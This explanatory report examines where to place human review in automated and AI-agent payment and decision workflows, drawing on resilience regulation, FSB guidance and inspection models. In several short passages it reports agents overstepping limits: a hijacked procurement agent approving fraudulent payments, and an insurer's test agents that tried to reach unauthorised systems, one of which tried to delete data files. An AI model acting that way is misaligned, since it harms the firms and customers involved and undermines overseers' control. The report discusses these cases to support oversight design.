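# Where to place human review in automated decision workflows, and how the choice affects operational resilience

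## Automated workflows, review points and operational resilience

An automated decision workflow is a chain of steps in which software takes in information about a case, makes a decision and acts on it, with each step using the previous step's output. Banks use them to score loan applications and screen payments, insurers to process claims, public agencies to assess entitlements, and software operators to release new code. Many run on fixed rules or on statistical models fitted to past cases. Organisations have recently begun to hand parts of the chain to AI agents, which combine a large language model (software trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language) with tools such as email, databases and payment systems. These agents can plan their own route to a goal and work without continuous human intervention, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption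 of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together.

A person may have to review the case at some point in such a chain before the next step runs. The workflow's designer has to choose that point, and the choice affects how many wrong decisions get through and how well the service copes when something breaks.

### A supplier payment, step by step

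Take a company that pays its suppliers through an automated workflow. The chain has five steps:

1. Read the invoice. Software extracts the supplier's name, the amount, the due date and the bank account from a document or an email.
2. Match it to an order. The software looks for a purchase order that fits the invoice, and usually for a record that the goods arrived.
3. Set or change the payee's bank details. A new supplier gets a new record. If a known supplier appears to have moved banks, the new account number overwrites the old one.
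4. Approve the amount.
5. Release the money. The software sends the payment instruction to the company's bank.

Releasing the money is the point of no return, after which nobody can easily undo the action. Until then, the company can correct an error by editing a record, but afterwards it has to ask for its money back from somebody who may already have moved it.

A high-stakes step is one where an error causes a large loss, is hard to reverse or affects many later cases. These properties don't always fall on the same step. The size of the loss depends mostly on the amount the company approves, and the payment can't be reversed once it is released. The bank-details step moves no money, and anyone can undo it in seconds before a payment goes out, but every later invoice from that supplier uses the account number entered there. If the account belongs to a fraudster, the invoices will still match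 their orders and show the right amounts, so a person who checks only the amounts can do that check correctly and still approve every stolen payment.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case in which an organisation lets an agent handle procurement approvals. The organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool well upstream of the payment, which nobody had thought of as risky, and inherits the agent's permissions. The attacker alters contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

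The agencies recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility to decide which ones need safeguards. The number of later cases an action affects should be a separate criterion, but they don't list it as one, although they write at length about errors that spread from one component to the next. Likelihood helps determine whether a check is worthwhile, but it doesn't make a step high-stakes, because a rare error in the bank details does as much damage as a common one.

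### Approval, watching, stopping and appeal

A review point is a place in a workflow where the next step cannot run until a person has approved, changed or rejected the case. "Oversight" is a broader term, and treating its forms as interchangeable causes much confusion. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, lists several forms of oversight in the consultation draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026).

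With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. The board suggests this where accuracy matters more than speed, as in approving a health insurance claim. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. A kill switch lets a person halt or restrict the system, which the board says can range from complete shutdown to a gradual handover to manual operation. Contestability lets the people affected appeal a decision, as when a customer challenges a loan refusal.

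In the supplier payment example, these arrangements differ mainly in when a person can intervene. An approver acts before the money leaves. Someone monitoring outgoing payments may not act in time if the payments go out quickly, and the Australian guidance warns that agents can outpace human monitoring. A kill switch stops payments that are still waiting but does nothing about those already sent. An appeal starts after the harm, typically when a supplier asks about a missing payment.

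Having a person approve everything would be impractical for most organisations, so most review points come with an escalation rule that decides which cases go to a person, for example by amount, by the software's confidence score or by novelty. The board classes intervention on low-confidence outputs as "human on the loop", which blurs the distinction between review points and alerts. A workflow has a review point if it holds a doubtful invoice until somebody decides, even though most invoices never reach that point, but not if the invoice goes ahead while somebody receives an alert. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that designers or operators must decide when an agent needs approval, rather than leaving that decision to the agent.

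### One person prepares, another approves

Review points are much older than AI. Finance departments have long required one person to prepare a payment and a different person to check and approve it. Bankers call this maker-checker or the four-eyes principle, and it is a form of separation of duties. Under this arrangement, a dishonest employee needs an accomplice to commit fraud, and a second person has a chance to catch honest mistakes.

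Suppose the preparer gets a share *p* of payments wrong, and the checker detects a share *c* of those wrong payments, called the catch rate. The share of all payments that go out wrong is then *p* × (1 − *c*). Each of these is an escaped error, meaning a wrong decision that passes every review point and takes effect. If the checker catches nothing, the error rate is unchanged, but the organization still pays a second salary.

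Much of the catch rate depends on whether the checker has independent evidence. Suppose a fraudulent email asks the company to pay a supplier into a new account. The checker could compare the new account number with the email, or phone the supplier on a number from the original contract, and either would count as a review. The account number will match the email even though the request is fraudulent, whereas the phone call has a real chance of exposing the fraud.

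Both sets of official guidance apply the practice to AI agents. The Financial Stability Board mentions requiring human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value, and denying agents access to payment systems so that a person has to execute the payment. The cyber agencies recommend splitting roles among agents so that one reads and another acts. They accept approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, but want a person to approve as well when the stakes are high. It is unclear how much protection several agents add, since two agents built on the same model may well misread an invoice in the same way.

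It's also unclear how far a machine can stand in for the human preparer. The board's June 2026 draft suggested adapting personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The board dropped the idea in the final October version, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, and now asks firms to recognise that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. That seems right, and it matters for review. An experienced approver knows the mistakes colleagues make, such as transposing digits or paying the same invoice twice, and looks for them. An agent's mistakes may be unlike any the approver has seen, and the agent can make them far faster than a clerk could.

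### Resilience, accuracy and uptime

Operational resilience is an organisation's ability to keep delivering its critical services through disruption and to recover them in time. The term has a precise use in UK finance, where the main text is *SS1/21 Operational resilience* (2021), which sets out what the Prudential Regulation Authority expects of the banks and insurers it supervises. The authority assumes that disruptions will happen from time to time, and it includes prevention, adaptation, response, recovery and learning in resilience.

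Uptime is the share of time a system is running, which is different from operational resilience. If a faulty update attaches the wrong bank account to every supplier overnight, the workflow can still read, match, approve and release all the next day without interruption. Uptime for that day would be 100%, even though every payment went to the wrong account. The Prudential Regulation Authority notes that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for instance when a firm cannot be sure of the integrity of its data.

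Resilience is also different from accuracy. A workflow can get almost every payment right for a year and still be fragile, because its few errors come all at once or because nobody remembers how to pay a supplier by hand when the software stops. A less accurate system may serve the company better in a crisis if its mistakes are small, scattered and correctable.

UK operational resilience rules focus on important business services, which are services whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten a firm's safety or the financial system. For each one, a firm sets an impact tolerance, the maximum disruption it has decided it can tolerate, always including a length of time. For example, a service might have to be restored within 24 hours, or not run below a certain percentage of normal capacity for a given period. The firm sets the limit by assuming that the disruption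 has already happened, whatever its cause and however unlikely. A limit that counts only interrupted transactions does not cover misdirected payments, so a firm that wants to cover wrong decisions also needs a measure such as the value of payments sent in error.

The European Union's equivalent term is "critical or important function", meaning one whose disruption would materially harm a financial firm's performance, continuity or compliance. The term comes from the Digital Operational Resilience Act, a 2022 regulation that covers technology risk, testing, incident reporting and outside technology suppliers, as EIOPA's *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* sets out.

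The Prudential Regulation Authority defines important business services as those provided to users outside the firm. This excludes internal services such as payroll or a bank's payments to its own suppliers, though firms must still examine any internal service on which an important one depends. If the bank runs the same five steps on behalf of its business customers, the service may well qualify. The steps work the same way in both cases, so the example applies to either.

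### What a review point can do for resilience

The obvious benefit of human review is prevention. If a reviewer rejects a false account number, no money moves. This works only if the review happens before the payment is released and the reviewer can see what is wrong.

Review can also reveal a failure sooner. An approver might let two changed account numbers through, then become suspicious at the third because all three accounts are at the same bank. Without that person, the company may learn of the problem weeks later from an unpaid supplier. This benefit depends on one person seeing several cases together, so a tool that assigns cases one at a time to many reviewers can remove it without anyone noticing.

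Review points can also contain errors. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which a small coordination flaw strains a system of agents until some of them produce invented outputs, which agents further down the chain accept as true. A review point between two steps can stop such output before later steps build on it. Containment is most valuable where one decision governs many cases. The Financial Stability Board reports on a large bank whose agent proposes new fraud detection rules, each of which the bank's fraud analysts approve before it goes live. The bank processes millions of payments a day, too many for people to inspect, but each rule is a single decision, and a bad one could wrongly block or allow many payments. Fraud losses fell by over 20% in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year compared with the same period of 2025. It is unclear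 from this figure how much the analysts' approval contributed and how much was due to the agent's proposals.

Review may also help with recovery. Approval records can show which supplier details a person last confirmed, giving the company a point to restart from. These records are useful because a chain of agents can leave logs so fragmented that investigators struggle to tell which component caused an error. Reviewers can also do the work by hand while the software is down, if there are enough of them and they still know how. A reviewer who has spent two years approving an agent's one-line summaries may no longer be able to match an invoice to an order.

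### When the review point is what fails

A review point can also fail. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's example, a firm cannot execute a trade until its risk managers clear it. The clearance process is therefore part of the chain that delivers the service, and trading stops if clearance does. Similarly, a payment that needs approval is held up if the approver is ill, locked out of the system or overloaded with other payments. During a disruption, doubtful cases increase while fewer staff are available, so a check that causes little delay on an ordinary day can push a service past its impact tolerance.

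Human review can also fail silently. Reviewers may approve whatever the software recommends, a tendency called automation bias that researchers have studied in some detail through experiments. The Financial Stability Board describes the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight as a misconception that undermines oversight, and advises firms to investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. A silent failure may be worse than having no review if the company has dropped its other safeguards because it trusts the reviewer.

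The alternative is to rely on limits and stop controls. The company could cap its total daily payments, bar payments to any account that has changed in the past week, restrict the agent's access to what its task requires, and keep the means to restore the previous day's supplier records. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend many such measures, including minimal permissions, rate limits, isolation and rollback, alongside human approval. Limits apply to every case and aren't affected by fatigue. But they only stop what their designers foresaw, so a fraudulent payment will go through if it is below the cap and made more than a week after the account changed. Limits can also disrupt legitimate work, as when a daily cap blocks a payroll run.

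A failure can affect more than a single payment. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board warned in its final text that highly autonomous agents may act outside intended boundaries and disrupt connected systems. The question is whether putting a person at a particular step helps the whole service withstand, contain and recover from failure, after accounting for the delay and the reviewer's own errors, and whether limits and stop controls would do as well or better. Five kinds of evidence bear on it. Official rules show what authorities require, but not whether the measures work. Mathematical models show how the best placement changes with error rates, costs and staffing. Experiments measure how often reviewers catch a wrong case, usually under artificial conditions. Failure reports show where the last human check was,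 but they leave out the failures that reviewers prevented. Data from working operations come closest to ordinary practice, but they record speed and volume far more often than harm.

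## What financial rules and supervisors require, and why unreviewed decisions make it harder

Operational resilience rules require banks and insurers to keep their services within limits, but firms choose how, and the rules do not require a person to approve automated decisions. Data protection and AI laws sometimes require human involvement, but mainly to protect individuals, and they would rarely apply to a company paying its suppliers. The case for review in finance therefore depends largely on whether a firm can meet its resilience duties without it.

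### What the resilience rules demand

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's binding requirements are in its rulebook, and SS1/21 explains how it expects firms to meet them. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets, set parallel rules in *PS21/3 Building operational resilience* (2021). Both sets of rules require a firm to identify its important business services, set an impact tolerance for each, map what each one depends on, and test whether it could stay within those tolerances during severe but plausible disruption. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to reach that standard. The map has to cover people, processes, technology, facilities and information. It must therefore include anyone who has to approve payments before they go out, but neither authority requires a firm to have such an approver.

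A bank that answers to both authorities may need two tolerances for one service, because the Prudential Regulation Authority looks at the safety of the firm and the financial system, while the Financial Conduct Authority looks at harm to customers. If the bank runs the supplier payment workflow for its business customers, wrong decisions will probably breach the tolerance for customer harm first, because a few hundred small firms that can't pay their suppliers may be in serious trouble while the bank is still sound.

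DORA, which has applied to financial firms in the EU since 17 January 2025, goes into more detail. Article 10 requires mechanisms that promptly detect anomalous activity, with alert thresholds that trigger the firm's incident response. Article 11 requires that response to limit damage and keep critical or important functions running. Article 12 covers backups and restoration, and requires checks and reconciliations after an incident to ensure that the recovered data is sound. Firms must also report major incidents to their supervisor and test the systems behind critical or important functions at least once a year. Firms that the authorities select must undergo simulated attacks at least every three years.

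A firm could do all of this without anyone reviewing a single case. DORA comes closest to requiring a review point in Article 9, which says firms must record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their technology systems. A new version of the payment software would need that approval, but a supplier's new account number probably would not, because it changes the data in the system and not the system itself. An error in the number can still misdirect payments, just as a software fault can.

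The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose standards national authorities put into their own rules, takes a similar approach in its *Principles for Operational Resilience* (2021). Its seven principles cover governance, operational risk management, business continuity, mapping, outside suppliers, incident management, and technology, including cyber security. A bank sets a tolerance for disruption to its critical operations, much like an impact tolerance. The committee asks banks to look for potential failures in people, processes and systems. An unreviewed high-stakes step is an obvious place to look, but the committee does not specify a remedy.

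### Where the law does ask for a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Firms can automate such decisions if a contract makes it necessary, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. In the contract and consent cases, the firm must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

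A lender can therefore comply in two ways. It can involve a loan officer in the decision, which creates a review point. Or it can rely on one of the exceptions and make someone available afterwards, in which case the refusal takes effect first and a person reviews only the cases where applicants complain. The second arrangement gives individuals redress but does little to stop a fault that wrongly refuses thousands of people overnight.

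Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, a decision can still count as "solely" automated if an employee just clicks "approve". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. A loan officer's review of the final decision therefore might not make up for a lack of review when the score is produced. The UK has since loosened its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows fully automated decisions in more cases, with the main restrictions now on sensitive data, but keeps the right to human intervention.

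The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, but for the most part it doesn't require a human in the loop, although it is the text people most often cite as doing so. High-risk systems include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness, price life and health insurance, or determine eligibility for public benefits. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

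A bank could satisfy all of that with a human on the loop and a kill switch. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list, where the law specifies both the point of review and the number of reviewers. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, apart from some exemptions in policing and border control.

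These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses just listed and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

| Text | Must a person review the case before it takes effect? | Would it reach the supplier payment workflow? |
|---|---|---|
| UK resilience rules | No | Yes, if the workflow is an important business service or supports one |
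| DORA | No, though changes to systems need approval | Yes, if an EU financial firm runs it, with stricter duties for critical or important functions |
| Basel principles | No | Yes, through national rules, if a bank treats it as a critical operation |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Sometimes; under the contract and consent exceptions a person need only be available afterwards | Only if the payee is an individual whom the decision significantly affects |
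| AI Act, Article 14 | Only for remote biometric identification | No |

### Mapping and detection when nobody reviews

Mapping is easiest when a workflow always takes the same route. The supplier payment has five steps in a fixed order, so a firm can list the people, systems and data behind each one. An agent that plans its own route may use one database for most invoices and a different one for a few, so the map records only what the agent has done so far. According to PYMNTS, the Financial Stability Board warns in its final text that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if they gain new tools or receive new prompts. A map may therefore become outdated within months even if nobody decided to change the workflow.

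Ramasamy, who answered the board's consultation as an individual, argues that risk should be assessed at the hand-off between agents, where information and accountability get lost, whereas firms' inventories and validation procedures tend to treat each model separately. This is one person's opinion, but it fits the supplier example. One agent correctly extracts the new account number from the fraudulent email and another correctly copies it into the record, but neither establishes whether the supplier sent the email. A firm that validated the two agents separately could pass both.

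A review point between those two agents would put a named person at the hand-off and give the map one fixed point that every change of account must pass through. A fixed rule could do much the same, for example by rejecting any new account number that does not also appear in a second, independent source. Either is easier to map than an agent that can decide for itself how to handle the change.

Unreviewed decisions also make problems harder to detect. The automatic alerts that DORA requires work well for things a designer can count, such as failed logins, rejected messages or a growing queue. Misdirected payments may not trigger any of these alerts, because every payment completes and the dashboards look normal. A reviewer who reads the cases can notice a problem that nobody set a threshold for, but only if they compare the payment with something other than the agent's own summary.

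The Financial Stability Board's June draft suggested that firms record the key intermediate steps an agent takes and watch for unusual tool use, such as queries to databases the agent doesn't need for its task. This should help reveal an agent that has strayed from its task or that an attacker controls. It would do little about the fraudulent account number, because reading emails and updating supplier records are part of the agent's job.

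### How far a fault spreads before someone stops it

The board warned in the same draft that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", as The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reported, and that staff may not be able to intervene quickly. A simple formula shows how speed affects the damage:

**Cases affected = decisions per hour × (hours to detect + hours to stop)**

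Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fault makes the payment workflow send 600 payments an hour to the wrong accounts. Staff notice after two hours and take another 15 minutes to halt the release step, so 600 × (2 + 0.25) = 1,350 payments go astray. Someone then has to trace each payment, ask the receiving bank to return it and pay the real supplier. At 20 minutes each, this takes 450 staff hours, or 45 hours for ten people working round the clock. Even though the system never went down, a firm that had promised to put things right within 24 hours would exceed its tolerance by 21 hours.

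Ten people can repair 30 payments an hour while the fault produces 600, so every minute before the fault is stopped adds 20 minutes of repair work. The team can repair 720 payments in 24 hours, so staff have to notice and stop the fault within 72 minutes to stay within tolerance. They have less time if the tolerance period starts before the repairs do.

Most of the delay in this example comes from detecting the fault. An instant kill switch would avoid 150 payments and five hours of repair, but 40 hours of repair would remain. Noticing the fault after one hour would reduce the total to 750 payments and 25 hours, just over the limit. If nobody notices until suppliers complain three days later, the same ten people would need about 60 days to repair 43,350 payments.

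If reviewers check every payment and catch half of the wrong ones, with nothing else changed, 675 still get through and the repair takes 22.5 hours, within the tolerance. In practice the first few rejections should also help the firm detect the failure sooner, so the benefit could be much larger. But reviewing 600 payments an hour at two minutes each takes 20 people, twice as many as the repair team. The firm could get the same 22.5 hours by doubling the repair team instead, and it would need the extra ten people only after a failure.

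Where the review takes place changes this calculation. If one bulk update to supplier bank details misdirects all 600 payments made each hour, one person reviewing that update could prevent them all from going astray. The review takes minutes, though its success depends on how often reviewers catch such errors.

A limit could also bring the firm within tolerance. If the software released no more than 100 payments an hour to accounts that changed in the past week, the same fault would affect 225 payments, which ten people could repair in 7.5 hours. Rules on automated trading already rely on similar limits, with checks on each order before it reaches the market. The limit would not help if the fault were elsewhere, such as in the amounts, and it would delay some legitimate payments.

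The formula counts a £50 error and a £5 million error equally, and treats a payment as no harder to recover after two hours than after two minutes. But fraudsters move money on quickly, and where the law requires payments to arrive within seconds, they become unrecoverable almost immediately. A firm that sets its tolerance in pounds as well as hours would need a second version of the formula that includes the average value of a wrong payment.

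Recovery plans often assume that the firm has lost a system or some data. Restoring last night's supplier records may take only minutes and corrects the account numbers, but it doesn't recover money already sent to the wrong accounts. Even when the payments were automated, staff have to recover the money through phone calls, recall requests and arguments over who bears the loss. AI may not speed this up much for now, since the Financial Stability Board noted in its draft that fewer AI tools exist for recovering from cyber incidents than for other parts of cyber security.

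Staff also need to know how to decide cases themselves. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the board's final report includes workforce deskilling among the risks. Regularly reviewing even a sample of cases would preserve some of the staff's skills, provided that the reviewers see the original documents.

### Reporting and testing

Under DORA's detailed rules, a firm must send its supervisor a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report follows within 72 hours of that notice, and a final one within a month. Because the 24-hour limit runs from awareness, a firm that doesn't notice a fault for three days can still meet the reporting deadline, but the supervisor hears about the incident after most of the harm has happened.

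The firm must also know how large the incident is, because one of several criteria for a major incident is whether it affects more than 10% of the service's average daily transactions. If the workflow runs all day and the 600 faulty payments an hour are its entire output, it makes 14,400 payments a day, and 1,350 is 9.4% of that. Another ten minutes before the stop would raise the share above 10%. A firm with no record of which cases a person checked may have to reconstruct how many were affected from logs while it is still trying to stop the payments.

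It is also unclear whether a wrong decision counts as an incident. DORA's general definition is an unplanned event that compromises the security of network and information systems and harms data or services. A hijacked agent clearly fits this definition, but a lending agent that misreads its instructions and refuses the wrong applicants may not if the systems are otherwise working as designed. The rules are clearer for payments, because DORA's wider definition for banks and payment firms covers payment incidents whether or not technology caused them.

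The UK's Financial Conduct Authority says firms will have to report serious AI failures and near-misses under the rules that already cover major incidents, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Near-misses are hard to collect from an unreviewed step. When a reviewer rejects a false account number, the rejection is a record of a near-miss, with a date and a reason. Without review, the firm sees errors only after they have taken effect, unless an automatic limit blocks some of them and somebody reads the log of blocked payments.

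The last duty is testing. The Financial Conduct Authority's suggested scenarios include the corruption or manipulation of critical data, which is the main danger when nobody reviews decisions, and the loss of key people, which is the danger when a workflow depends on reviewers. A firm with a review point should also test what happens when half the approvers are ill, the queue is growing, and somebody must decide whether to hold the payments or let them go.

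Agents are harder to test than fixed software because their mistakes depend on what they read. DIGIT describes a large life insurer from the case studies in the Financial Stability Board's final report. During testing, the insurer found that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. These findings are good evidence for testing agents before deployment and denying them permissions they don't need. They are weaker evidence for human approval, because an approver who sees only a payment request wouldn't know that the agent had also tried to delete something.

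The scenarios that firms share are beginning to include such failures. The Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, a UK forum of authorities and firms, keeps a library of severe but plausible scenarios. According to the Financial Stability Board's draft, the 2026 edition includes an attacker who uses AI agents to get round a firm's internal controls, create staff accounts and commit fraud through them at scale. This is a concern for any firm that relies on a second approver, because an attacker who can create staff accounts may be able to use one to give the second approval. A useful test would check whether the approval step confirms the approver's identity as well as the approval.

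### What authorities now advise for AI agents

The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 draft includes human oversight among its 12 sound practices. The board considers oversight meaningful only if the people involved have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It suggests that firms reward the quality of oversight decisions and assign monitoring to staff who didn't build the system. Firms would also look for reviewers who rubber-stamp an agent's recommendations and for those who constantly override them, since frequent overrides may mean that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal.

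Besides approval above a set transaction value, the draft recommends that a person approve an agent's high-risk actions and any step outside its original scope. It also recommends setting triggers for changing the form of oversight as performance changes, so a firm could let small payments run unreviewed in normal times and require approval again if errors rise. It accepts machines doing some of the monitoring, as long as the firm and its people remain accountable.

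The final text of 15 October 2026 keeps the 12 practices. CNA reports that the board strengthened its recommendations on agents, citing consultation feedback, firms' growing interest and the distinct risks of agents. The board dropped the "synthetic employees" idea. It now regards more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval.

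A risk-based trigger can place review at steps that a value threshold would miss. For example, changing a payee's bank details moves no money, so it would not trigger a value-based review, and whoever controls the new account can then keep each invoice below the threshold. However, a risk-based trigger also gives the firm more room to misjudge, since anyone can tell whether a payment exceeds £10,000 but people may disagree about whether an action is risky.

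None of this is binding. The board calls its practices a menu and says they are not an international standard. Lawyers nevertheless expect them to influence supervision, both in Mondaq's *The FSB’s Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption* and in Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*. The Linklaters article suggests that supervisors may come to use them to judge whether firms meet existing duties, including those on operational resilience. If the lawyers are right, a bank that breaches its impact tolerance may have to explain why an agent could change bank details without approval, even though no resilience rule required that approval.

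The Financial Conduct Authority has taken a similar line without writing new rules. On 19 October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice, with 20 short case studies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI In UK Financial Services* (2026) summarises good practice as including meaningful human oversight, clear escalation routes and trained oversight staff. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* describes the authority's subsequent guidance on agents. Firms must show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have and what controls they need in real time and under stress. The authority also asks firms to consider whether to accept payments that a customer's own agent has instructed. For those payments, the missing review would be on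 the customer's side, where the bank can't add one.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. Firms would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how far they rely on it, and apply stronger controls to uses with higher ratings. Reliance includes how much autonomy the firm grants the system, so removing a review point should in principle raise the rating and lead to other controls. In January 2026, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which oversees Singapore's digital sector, published a voluntary framework for AI agents in any industry. It advises organisations to limit agents' autonomy and their access to tools and data in advance, and to define significant checkpoints that require human approval.

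The Reserve Bank of India's August 2024 draft principles on model risk in lending would require lenders to have each model independently validated before use and to review it at least once a year. Validation is a form of review, because a model that fails doesn't go live, but it protects against models that are flawed from the start. If a model passed in January and received corrupted data in May, it would go on deciding loans until something else caught the problem.

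### The case against approving everything

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in June 2026 that it is unrealistic to have a person approve every action an agent takes. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an agent handles 600 payments an hour and takes ten actions on each, such as opening an email, searching for an order and reading a delivery note. Someone who spends 30 seconds on each action can approve 120 an hour, so the firm would need 50 reviewers at any time to cover all 6,000. They would spend most of their time on steps that can't do any harm, and could easily miss the few that can.

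This is a strong argument against reviewing every action but a much weaker one against reviewing a few. Of the ten actions, perhaps one changes a supplier's record and one releases the money. The Financial Stability Board's risk-based triggers and the Singapore framework's significant checkpoints are both compatible with Breeden's position. The remaining dispute is over how many checkpoints a firm needs and whether a limit could replace some of them.

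Many UK firms have not yet had to settle this. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of firms on 26 October 2026. According to Legal 500, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. The results may not hold for the whole sector, but they suggest that a person commonly decides whether to act on an agent's output today, and that the resilience problem will grow as firms remove that person.

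In the consultation, the industry objected to prescriptive rules. FSB (2026) lists banking associations from the United States, Germany and Spain among the respondents. The Global Financial Markets Association welcomed the draft in its letter of 21 July (GFMA, 2026). Since the board had already disclaimed any prescriptive approach, the objection is best read as a worry that supervisors will later measure firms against a menu that was meant to be optional.

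The industry's side has a good argument. A rule that fixed approval at £10,000 would load reviewers with large, routine payments to suppliers the firm has used for years, while fraudsters avoided review by sending invoices for £9,900. The rule would also be slow to change, whereas an agent's abilities can change as soon as it gets a new tool. A firm that could show it stays within tolerance through caps, delays and quick reversal would still have to pay for approvals that add little.

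Flexible duties are hard to enforce before something goes wrong. A supervisor can check in an afternoon whether two people confirmed each biometric match, but checking whether oversight is "meaningful" requires knowing how often reviewers catch a wrong case. No text discussed here sets a minimum catch rate. Firms could measure that rate by inserting known errors into the review queue. They could also time how long staff take to notice and stop a simulated fault, put both delays into the formula, and compare the resulting repair time with their tolerance. Those measurements would give a firm better grounds for omitting a review point at a high-stakes step than a general assurance that its controls are proportionate.

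## Models of which step to review

A reviewer can check a case after any step of a workflow, just as an inspector can check products after any stage of a production line. Operations researchers have modelled where to place factory inspections since the 1960s, and recent work applies similar mathematics to chains of AI steps. These models show what the best position depends on, but their answers are only as reliable as the error rates and costs used as inputs.

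### What factory inspection models balance

Lindsay and Bishop (1964), in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, looked for the inspection points on a production line, and the share of items to inspect at each, that would minimize the total cost of inspecting items and scrapping bad ones. The manufacturer could either set a quality level for the goods leaving the factory or put a price on each defective item that got out. Similarly, a bank can look for the cheapest review plan that keeps escaped errors below its impact tolerance, or it can assign a dollar cost to each escaped error.

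The position of an inspection matters because a defect usually gets more expensive as the item moves through production. Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding (2006) explain in *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies* that a factory that inspects only finished goods spends little on inspection but has to scrap expensive items. Inspecting earlier costs more, but the factory scraps cheaper, half-made items and can trace the cause more easily. Other models add the cost of repairs or of defects that reach customers. Raz surveyed this work in 1986. In *Optimal allocation of inspection effort over a finite planning horizon*, Kogan and Raz minimise the cost of inspections plus the penalties for undetected defects.

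The best-known result is that, at each possible inspection point, the cheapest plan is to inspect either every item or none. *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning* (Trippi, 1968) credits this result to Lindsay and Bishop for defects that can't be repaired and to White for defects that can. For example, if a review costs $4 and saves $5 on average, each additional review gains another dollar on average, so it is cheapest to review every case. If a review saves only $3, each one loses a dollar on average, so it is cheapest to review none.

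Under these assumptions, checking 10% of payments is never the cheapest plan. It may still be worth doing, because the models assume a known error rate, which a firm often has to estimate by sampling its payments. The result also assumes that cases are alike. If software can separate risky cases from safe ones, the all-or-nothing choice applies to each group separately, so an escalation rule can cost less than either full review or none. The cost of a review also stops being constant once cases queue for a few busy reviewers.

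Five steps with a possible review after each give 32 plans, which a firm could compare by hand, but 30 steps give more than a billion. *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* (White, 1969) turns the choice of plan into a search for the shortest route. Each possible inspection point is a stop on the route, and the length of the link between two stops is the expected cost of running the line from one to the other without inspection and then inspecting at the second. The shortest route from start to finish gives the cheapest set of inspections. Trippi used a variation on an earlier version of this method.

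This works because the inspectors in Trippi's model never miss a defect. Every item leaves inspection free of defects, so the cost of the next link doesn't depend on what happened before it. Human reviewers do miss errors, which then carry over into the steps that follow.

When is it best to check only at the end? Suppose there will be a final check anyway and the firm is considering an extra one earlier. The extra check pays for itself only if

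**catch rate × share of cases wrong × cost avoided by catching the error early > cost of the check**

A main reason to inspect early in a factory is to avoid wasting work on defective items, but this saving almost disappears when software does the work. If 5% of a factory's items are defective and each item still needs 100 dollars of work, a perfect early inspection saves an average of 5 dollars per item, so it is worth doing if it costs 4 dollars. In a payment workflow where 1% of invoices are wrong and the remaining processing costs 10 cents per invoice, it saves an average of a tenth of a cent per invoice.

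A single check at the end is therefore best if the final reviewer can still see every fault, fixing a fault then costs no more than fixing it earlier, and nothing irreversible has happened yet. For the supplier payment, the check has to come just before the money is released.

Trippi also found that putting inspections in slightly the wrong places had fairly little effect on total cost. This result may not carry over from factories to payments, because a faulty radio can be returned for repair but a fraudster won't give back the money.

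A bigger weakness is that 32 of the 58 papers Mandroli and colleagues classified assume perfect inspectors. The rest allow for errors, but none of this literature distinguishes a human inspector from a measuring device, because both enter the equations as a pair of error rates. That is reasonable for a gauge, which works equally well anywhere on the line, but a person's catch rate may depend on how many cases arrive, how rare the errors are and what evidence is available at that step. The position of the review would then partly determine the catch rate, which the models treat as given.

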